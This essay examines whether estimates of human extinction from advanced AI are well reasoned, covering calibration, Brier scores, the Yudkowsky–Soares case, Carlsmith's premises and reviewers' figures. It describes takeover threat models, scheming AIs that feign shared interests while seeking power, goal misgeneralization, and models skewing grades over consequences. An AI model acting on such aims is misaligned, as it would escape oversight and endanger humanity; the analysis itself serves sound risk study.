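# Are estimates of human extinction from advanced AI well reasoned?

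## What a probability of extinction claims and how to judge it

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think that systems far more capable than humans could kill everyone, and many of them estimate the probability. The informal name for such an estimate is p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. These estimates range from near zero to above 99%. For years they circulated mostly among AI researchers and the online communities around them.

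These estimates reached a wide public in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned in a post on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system's aims to match what its makers intended), replied the next day that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the sentence from Hubinger that caused most of the controversy: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all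 mental work.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took the reply for a gaffe, or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. The article compared the odds with the risk passengers would accept from an aircraft maker. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that when an "alignment science lead" says 10%, the public hears an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Others found the figure unremarkable. The mathematician Timothy Gowers remarked in October that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) also says he does not know how worried to be.

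### What the quoted numbers refer to

Hubinger's 10% was for the "next decade", which from September 2026 ends in 2036. Within days, people were repeating it with a deadline of 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made this error, and so did Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), a few lines after quoting the original correctly. They probably confused Hubinger's "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade". The error is large, because if a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only a little over four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, and fewer if the danger grows as AI advances.

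Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also reported the figure with a condition, as the chance "without proper safeguards". Those words are missing from the post as Stanciuc quotes it. The condition changes what the figure means. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of proper safeguards, and that they would remove the danger completely, then a 10% chance overall means a 20% chance without safeguards. A "10%" estimate therefore expresses a different level of worry depending on whether it includes the condition.

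The outcome a probability refers to can also change when others repeat the estimate. Asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restated this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But Amodei gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", so his 25% also includes every bad outcome short of extinction, and his remark as Axios reports it has no deadline. The restatement is understandable, since Axios explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity.

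Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the choice of outcome matters. Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, once put AI takeover at 22% and most humans dying because of a takeover at 11%. He gave another 9% to most humans dying for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war, which brings the total for most humans dying to 20%. He also gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces these estimates. Any of 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% could defensibly be reported as his p(doom), but none is a probability of extinction, because even the estimates of deaths are for most humans rather than all.

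*Extinction* means the death of all humans, though some surveys count the death of nearly all. *Existential catastrophe* includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment by AI. A person can therefore consistently think disempowerment likely and extinction unlikely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve *catastrophic* for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that "doom" in ordinary use covers extinction, disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation.

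The probability also depends on the deadline, so an estimate quoted without one tells the reader very little. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In September 2026, their median estimate was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The estimate for 2100 was 26 times the one for 2030, although the same models made both on the same day for the same outcome.

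An estimate also depends on what it assumes. Christiano warned in September 2026 that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its condition in the title. Someone can make such a claim and still give a low overall estimate if they doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe on that tenth-of-humanity scale by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid.

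### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

Once the outcome, deadline and condition are fixed, a figure such as 10% expresses a *credence*, a degree of belief in a claim stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in extinction by 2036 is as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten without looking. A credence describes a state of mind, and a person can have one without having counted any past extinctions. This is how Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, could tell CNN both that the chance was 10% to 20% and that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner's article reports both remarks). There is a separate dispute about whether a wild guess should be stated as a number at all.

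Credences can still be better or worse, and the usual check is *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated person calls 10% likely will happen. Weather forecasters can quickly learn how well calibrated they are because they see the outcomes of their forecasts every day.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without telling likely events from unlikely ones, so researchers often use the *Brier score*, which rewards both. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The three invented forecasters below answer the same ten questions, and one of the ten events happens.

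| Forecaster | Probability given to the event that happened | Probability given to each of the nine that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| B | 1% | 1% | 0.098 |
| C | 80% | 2% | 0.004 |

A missed by 0.9 once and by 0.1 nine times, so A's score is (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.09. A is perfectly calibrated and scores slightly better than B, who is overconfident. C scores much better than both because C had some idea which event would happen.

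### Why one outcome settles so little

Suppose A and B instead answer a single question, whether AI will kill everyone by 2036, and everyone survives. A said 10% and scores 0.01, while B said 1% and scores 0.0001. B has the better score, but that would be true in any world where people survived to compare the two. If there were ten Earths and one died, A would have the better score over all ten, as in the table, yet people on every surviving Earth would see B ahead.

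The *likelihood ratio* shows how little survival favours B over A. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. B gave survival a probability of 0.99 and A gave it 0.90, so the ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour B by about 52 to 48. Reaching ten-to-one odds in B's favour would take about 24 independent survivals like this one, or 240 years at a decade each.

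Extinction would be far more informative, because it is ten times as likely on A's view as on B's, but nobody would be left to update. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can look at the record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the tournaments that identified superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions, mostly about world events. In his method, a forecaster ties each prediction to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test a prediction that all humans will die.

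Survival does count heavily against anyone who was nearly sure of extinction by a given date. If a third forecaster had said 95% by 2036, survival would be 18 times as likely on A's view as on theirs. But people with very high estimates rarely predict extinction by a fixed date, because their claim is conditional on superintelligence. If nobody builds it before 2036, survival until then isn't evidence against their claim. Surviving the next year is also only weak evidence against someone who puts most of the danger in the 2040s.

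### Six tests that do not need the outcome

People can examine an estimate long before its deadline, and even if the deadline never arrives. Six questions are worth asking of any p(doom).

1. Does it name an outcome and a date, precisely enough that strangers would later agree on whether it came true? The Forecasting Research Institute's survey does: it counts an event as a catastrophe only if over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. "Human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a phrase of the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks, does not, and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what those similarly bad outcomes could possibly be.

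2. Does it cohere with the same person's related estimates? Over any given period extinction cannot be likelier than the death of a tenth of humanity, and a catastrophe from AI cannot be likelier than a catastrophe from any cause. Christiano's numbers hold up: 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death by other routes and 15% for other ways of ruining the future add up to his 46%.

3. Are the steps visible? Someone who multiplies an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives by a 50% chance that it is misaligned (its aims differ from those its makers intended) and a 25% chance that it then kills everyone arrives at 10%, and a critic can go straight for the 25%. With a bare 10% the critic can only argue about the speaker's reputation.

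4. Does it allow for the argument being wrong? The term for this is *model uncertainty*, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself mistaken. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) tried to list everything that might cause a global catastrophe, then gave one of its highest probabilities to "probably not thinking of some stuff".

5. Does the forecaster have a record on related questions? Nobody has one on extinction, but smaller harms do arrive, and Harford suggests that they may say something about the larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey therefore also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

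6. Has the forecaster said in advance what evidence would change the number? McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find such evidence, and came away with 75 forecasting questions.

Some of these criteria are easy to meet. A person can give a precise and coherent estimate with no basis for it, and splitting a hunch into five steps may only produce five hunches. Precision and coherence are more useful for screening out estimates, because an estimate that lacks them is not yet definite enough to assess.

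The allowance for error matters more, because it means that an extreme estimate, whether high or low, needs an argument that is almost certainly sound. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. That is 500 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same allowance lowers very high estimates. If an argument for 99% has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk is about 71%.

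Judging forecasters by their record is difficult because someone has to decide which questions are related. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. The superforecasters' good record on elections and wars evidently did not carry over to AI. This doesn't show that they also underestimate the danger, since a person may misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill anyone. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises another concern, about the AI forecasters that now match the best humans on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Many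 claims about extinction take that form. Most estimates of the danger also depend on the arrival of human-level AI, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find no set of resolved forecasts on that question that could be used to check anyone's calibration.

Forecasters who say in advance what evidence would raise their estimate must also lower it if that evidence doesn't appear. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10%, and a warning sign with a 20% chance of appearing would raise it to 30%. If the sign doesn't appear, the estimate must fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Someone who becomes more worried when AI systems misbehave in tests, and also when they behave well because they might be hiding something, breaks this rule unless some third result would reduce the worry. A sceptic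 who finds every new AI ability irrelevant reasons no better. Sarma and colleagues propose specific triggers for revising forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. For example, if AI completed software projects of several weeks on its own, people who expect a long wait would have to reconsider.

### Four positions

Most participants in the argument hold one of four views. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. A middle group breaks the path to catastrophe into steps, gives each a probability, and usually arrives at an estimate between a few percent and a few tens of percent. Others think extinction from AI is very unlikely, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes,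 reject such estimates because they think forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches about extinction more credible than anyone else's.

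## The case that extinction is close to certain

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes the best-known case that extinction is close to certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. The title leaves out some conditions that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supplies in *Book Review*: everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". Yudkowsky and Soares hope that governments will ban superintelligence.

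Yudkowsky opposes putting a number on the risk. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, explains in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that Yudkowsky's estimates have been extremely unstable. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. Yudkowsky was already pessimistic before ChatGPT. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an April Fool's Day 2022 post, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy because humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard.

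### The argument step by step

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can say what each line is for. To make a large AI model, companies instead start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure repeatedly nudges those numbers towards values that make the output score better. Prometheus Root's summary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that its authors describe modern AI as "grown". The developers choose the training material and the scoring, but nobody writes down the aims the finished system will have, and nobody can reliably read them off the numbers.

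Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training will probably not produce the aims the developers intended. In their online supplement, which Harms quotes, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI may come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its trainer, any of which would lead it to paint the barn. The difference shows only later, when the AI is clever enough to find better ways of getting what it prefers. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

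They expect the resulting AI to have "weird, strange, alien preferences that they pursue to the point of human extinction". It would not need to hate people to do this, because almost any ambitious aim is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, including those people are using, and with nobody around who could switch the system off or build a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that in the conflict that follows, a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best players. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, uses the board game Go to show how quickly AI can pass human ability. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

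There would also be no second try. Engineers usually get difficult things right by failing and fixing what went wrong. They can do that with AI systems too weak to do much damage, but a method that works on those may fail on a system that can kill everyone, and then nobody would be left to fix it.

### Why they think the outcome is easy to predict

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say it is easy to predict that the makers of a superintelligence would lose control of it, though they don't claim to know what it would do. We can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. For example, we can predict that a chess novice will lose to a grandmaster without predicting the moves, which would require playing as well as the grandmaster.

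They also think a safe outcome is a narrow target. Harms describes alignment as searching for a small region in a space of nearly infinite dimensions, where missing in any direction means failure. A misaligned AI could then cause extinction in several ways. It may kill people for their resources or to stop them from interfering, or they may die as a side effect of its industry. Preventing one of these would not prevent the others.

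The chess comparison is good evidence about who would win a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity. A novice predictably loses to a grandmaster because the grandmaster is much stronger and is trying to win. A superintelligence is stronger by definition, but people disagree about whether it would act against humanity at all, and the comparison is not evidence about that. The argument that there are many routes to disaster has the same weakness, because an AI that had the intended aims would take none of them. So nearly all the confidence has to come from the claim that training will fail to produce the intended aims and that nobody will correct the failure in time.

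### Does an AI want anything?

An older objection is that software has no aims. Gowers has come to doubt it. In a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill us. The recording never appeared, and Gowers thinks this was probably because he had little to offer beyond what he now calls "layer-1 arguments", the ones that occur to people when they first consider a question. Layer 2 is the common replies to those, layer 3 is the replies to layer 2, and so on. He compares people who stop at layer 1 with climate deniers who repeat a point that a two-second search would answer.

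One reply to the objection that AI has no wants is that an AI can act as if it wants something without feeling anything. A chess program has no desire to win in the human sense, but it defends its king, and an opponent who expects this will predict its moves better. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, attributes this argument to the book's third chapter and calls it subtle, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* likewise argues that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The chess example does not establish this either, because the program acts as if it has a goal only within the game.

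That reply has become weaker. AI companies now deliberately build agents that pursue a goal through long tasks and work around obstacles, which is most of what must be true for the argument to hold. When Changing Lanes reposted its review, it also reported an Anthropic experiment that is evidence against its own position. Researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models judged positively about 74% of the time when told that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3% of the time when told that a positive judgement would. The models evidently gave weight to a consequence outside the grading task. This is evidence that AI systems can have aims, but not that those aims are dangerous, because the preference was a kind one and may be an imitation of human sympathy.

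Gowers read the book within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. He has joined the advisory panel of an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, which Jacob Tsimerman founded after winning a Fields Medal. But Gowers remains too uncertain to argue for any position. His case suggests that an intelligent outsider can give up an initial objection, take the danger much more seriously, and still be far from 99% certain. This seems to me the right response, because a good rejoinder removes a reason for dismissing the argument but doesn't establish its later steps.

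### Do bad aims outnumber good ones?

According to one counting argument, a trained AI will almost certainly have aims that are bad for humans, because vastly more possible aims are bad for humans than good. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a version of this argument from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. That version concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share human interests while planning to gain power. The argument is that there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, because a schemer could have many different goals, whereas a non-schemer's motives must be benign.

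Belrose and Pope object that the number of possible aims is little evidence of which ones training selects. Suppose there are a million possible aims and only one is acceptable. If training picked an aim at random, the chance of a good result would be one in a million. If training makes the acceptable aim ten million times as likely as any particular bad one, the chance is about 91%, even though there are still a million possible aims. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the counting argument with the creationist argument that evolution could never have found working proteins because hardly any of the possible ones would work. The creationist argument fails because natural selection doesn't draw proteins at random.

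AI provides a similar example. A large neural network could fit its training data in countless ways, most of which would give nonsense on new data. In practice, networks usually do well on new data, though someone who only counted the possible fits would expect them to fail.

The better answer to Belrose and Pope uses the barn example instead of the counting argument. Training can only reward behaviour, so if two aims lead to the same behaviour throughout training, it can't favour the intended one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this on a small scale in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an AI player to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the player often ignored it and ran to the right. But moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed most of the problem. The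 fix was easy because the researchers knew what to vary. Harms doubts that developers will know what to vary for a superintelligence, which will meet technologies not yet invented, much as evolution could not prepare humans for condoms.

Evolution is also only one case. With no other information, Laplace's rule of succession (add one to the number of misses and two to the number of trials) gives a two-in-three chance of another miss after one miss in one trial. Reaching 95% would take 18 misses out of 18. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the comparison illustrates a mechanism and was never meant as a statistic of this kind. In his account, selecting for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives that merely balance out to success in training. Bensinger sees the same thing in current AI models, where a fault that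 developers have patched returns when a user switches to Portuguese.

This makes a bad miss quite plausible, but it doesn't show how often the drives would be bad enough to matter. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. (Barnett and his co-authors acknowledge that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.) Harms gives the complaint some support when he says he would not believe today's models were aligned even if every check came out well. He can consistently hold that good behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones, but then bad behaviour in weak systems can't be very strong evidence either.

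### Would wrong aims leave room for humans?

Even if training fails to give an AI the intended goals, extinction doesn't automatically follow. Humans are far cleverer than monkeys and haven't wiped them out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also objects that existing AI systems have shown no malice. Mowshowitz replies in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that indifference is enough, since humans destroy many things they don't care about and even some that they like. That answers the point about malice, but the comparison with monkeys is harder to dismiss, because a very powerful AI might spare some humans if it liked them even slightly.

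An AI's aims might also be modest. Harms accepts that it may be possible to build an AI that doesn't want power enough to fight for it, and his own research aims to do this. But he doubts that companies will choose such an AI, because they want the most effective agents possible. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggests that even a superintelligence with the wrong aims might be tolerable if it disliked risk and kept its promises, because people could then make deals with it. Bensinger replies that such deals need an honest AI, and that nobody knows how to guarantee one.

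These possibilities matter more for extinction than for takeover. An AI that seized control and left some people alive would confirm most of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about training, but the claim in their title that everyone dies would still be false.

### Is there really only one try?

MacAskill's main disagreement is with this step. Bensinger quotes him as saying that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He would ask first whether humans can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether humans and that AI together can align the next, more capable one, and so on. Researchers could also test each system in many environments, which evolution never did. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and has given 1% to 10% as his own range for existential risk from AI.

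Bensinger replies that these tools are unlikely to be sufficient if companies race, and that slower progress helps only as much as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. The comparison assumes too much, because chemistry cannot turn lead into gold in any amount of time, whereas MIRI wants a ban so that alignment research has time to catch up. If more time would help, the question is how much the research needs.

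A better reply to MacAskill's plan is that people may be unable to check an AI's work on alignment. In an interview that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that proposes an alignment method whose early predictions all come true while the system is too weak to kill anyone, but which fails once it is strong enough. He adds that in ten years people couldn't decide whether he or Paul Christiano, both honest humans, was right about alignment, and that they would now have to judge the work of an alien that may be lying. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't mean the plan must fail, because an AI can also produce work that people can test and help find faults in the work of other AIs.

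Some critics think the argument requires a sudden leap in ability. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds some of the book's premises insufficiently explained, and Mowshowitz reports that she treats such a leap as one of them. Mowshowitz and Harms both deny that the argument requires one. But without a leap, there is more time for the kind of intermediate work MacAskill describes, and the claim that all of it will fall short needs more support. In his last reply to Bensinger, MacAskill said he still could not see how anyone could be so confident that none of it would be enough.

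### Where the 2.6% comes from

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog rejects the book's near-certainty at every step and estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He lists five things that could prevent it and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares did not answer him, but Harms did.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Bulldog's probability | Harms's reply |
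|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | A ban is what MIRI hopes for, so this is no objection to the book |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable aims | 70% | Current models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | Several of the proposed methods have already failed if ordinary training has |
| A frightening near miss leads to a shutdown | 60% | People must notice, unite, win and then keep the ban in place |
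| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | It could copy itself, earn money, recruit people and use robots |

The chances of failure multiply to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Harms objects to both the individual figures and their multiplication, but his most useful point is that the book's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence. The claim could still be true if nobody builds superintelligence, or if a near miss persuades governments to ban it. Leaving out the rows for those two possibilities raises Bulldog's estimate to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, which is the figure to compare with Yudkowsky's supposed 99%.

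Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether anyone will give an AI the right aims. Bulldog's two alignment rows together give a 91% chance that someone will. If he became certain that nobody would, his estimate would rise from 7.2% to 80%. Only the difference between 80% and 99% comes from disagreement about whether an AI could defeat humanity.

Harms's reply on aims is uneven. He argues that training on human approval teaches an AI to tell people what they want to hear, and that a slaveholder's approval would teach it to defend slavery. A reader pointed out that Bulldog had meant current alignment methods in general, and Harms conceded this after checking with him. Another objection was that an AI doesn't need a correct theory of ethics to be safe, only principles good enough to avoid irreversible mistakes. Harms agreed that those principles need not be perfect, but he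 wants a higher standard for AI than for people because an AI may become far more powerful. These objections make a success rate near zero harder to defend, though they don't establish Bulldog's 91%.

### Does the argument support 95%?

An estimate of 95%, given that someone builds superintelligence with current methods, leaves a 5% chance that humanity survives. That 5% has to include the chances that training works better than expected, that AI systems help to align their successors, that their aims leave room for people, and that the argument contains a mistake nobody has noticed. If MacAskill's step-by-step approach has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance of extinction is at most 80%, and nothing in the replies to him shows that one in five is too high.

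Harms says that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made an error, because the authors' pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. That failure is evidence for their view, but it isn't overwhelming. Suppose such a search had a 95% chance of failing if alignment is out of reach with current methods, and a 60% chance if it is merely hard. Someone who began at even odds between the two should then put the probability that alignment is out of reach at about 61%.

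Several sympathetic readers also stop short of near-certainty. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies" and thinks the book is overconfident. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, calls the first two parts of the book the best general introduction to the danger. The thesis did not persuade him, because the book leaves out counterarguments he considers crucial. Even Bensinger, when pressing MacAskill, argued only that nobody could be over 90% confident in the optimistic assumptions, which leaves "a double-digit chance" of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin.

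Without further evidence, the argument supports roughly the claim that building superintelligence with present methods would carry a substantial risk of extinction, quite possibly well above 10%. Harms says that anyone who puts this conditional risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Bulldog's estimate, 7.2%, is above that threshold.

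## The case for middling estimates built from several steps

Someone can take the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares seriously and still reach an estimate far below 99% by asking how likely each step is. People who reason this way usually put the risk between about 5% and 50%. They think several things have to go wrong before AI does permanent harm to humanity, and that each is likely enough to matter but not certain.

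Many well-known estimates fall in this range, though not all were calculated. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and the risk from AI at about one in ten. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports these as probabilities of extinction, but Ord's figures also cover other permanent losses of humanity's potential. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, well above the 10% to 20% he gave CNN. It also quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which includes harm from people and governments as well as from the AI itself.

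### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

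1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). Carlsmith's main doubt is that collections of narrower tools might do the same work.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%). Carlsmith expects perfect safety to be very hard, but thinks that good behaviour in the situations a system actually meets may be easier, and that ordinary testing will expose many faults.
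4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%). Smaller accidents would probably come first, so this premise requires that people fail to respond to them adequately.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%). A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, so there is a long way to go from premise 4 to premise 5.
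6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the first four probabilities gives a 13.5% chance of the trillion-dollar damage, and multiplying all six gives a 5.1% chance of human disempowerment. Humans could survive disempowerment, so 5.1% is not the chance of extinction. If disempowerment led to extinction half the time, the chance of extinction would be about 2.6%. Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that obeys them.

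In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to over 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising premise 5 alone from 40% to 80% would double the original estimate. Treating the first two premises as true instead would give 9.9%. That is more reasonable now than in 2021, since AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected and companies are competing to build systems that plan and act. But if AI arrives early, there is less time to work on alignment, so the probabilities of the later premises may also need to rise.

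A product of six numbers is very sensitive to all of them. Six steps at 90% give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 50% give 1.6%. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five premises raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, "depending on my mood" among other things.

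### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and twelve of them published overall estimates. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The highest, nearly four million times larger, was at least 77%, from Nate Soares, who explains it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The AI researcher Neel Nanda, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave estimates in between.

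| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
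| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |

The table shows where people disagree. Thorstad's estimate is tiny almost entirely because of premises 3 and 5. With Carlsmith's 40% for each, it would be 0.7%. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo differ most on premise 5, where Kokotajlo's probability is almost five times as high, and next on when the technology will arrive. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, because many AI systems would be competing with one another and defenders would have better cybersecurity, control over computing power and AI help of their own. Kokotajlo expected that once AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, it would almost certainly go on to take over.

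### Does splitting an argument push the answer down?

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky rejects this way of estimating altogether and says he has never used it. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but Trump's chance on prediction markets was 74%.

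Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by picturing the Trump of August 2015, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won four times. To see how much this can matter, suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%. But a candidate who passes it is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, and after four successes the chance of passing the next is almost 90%. The chance of passing all six stages is 27%, but someone who assigned 50% to every stage would get 1.6%.

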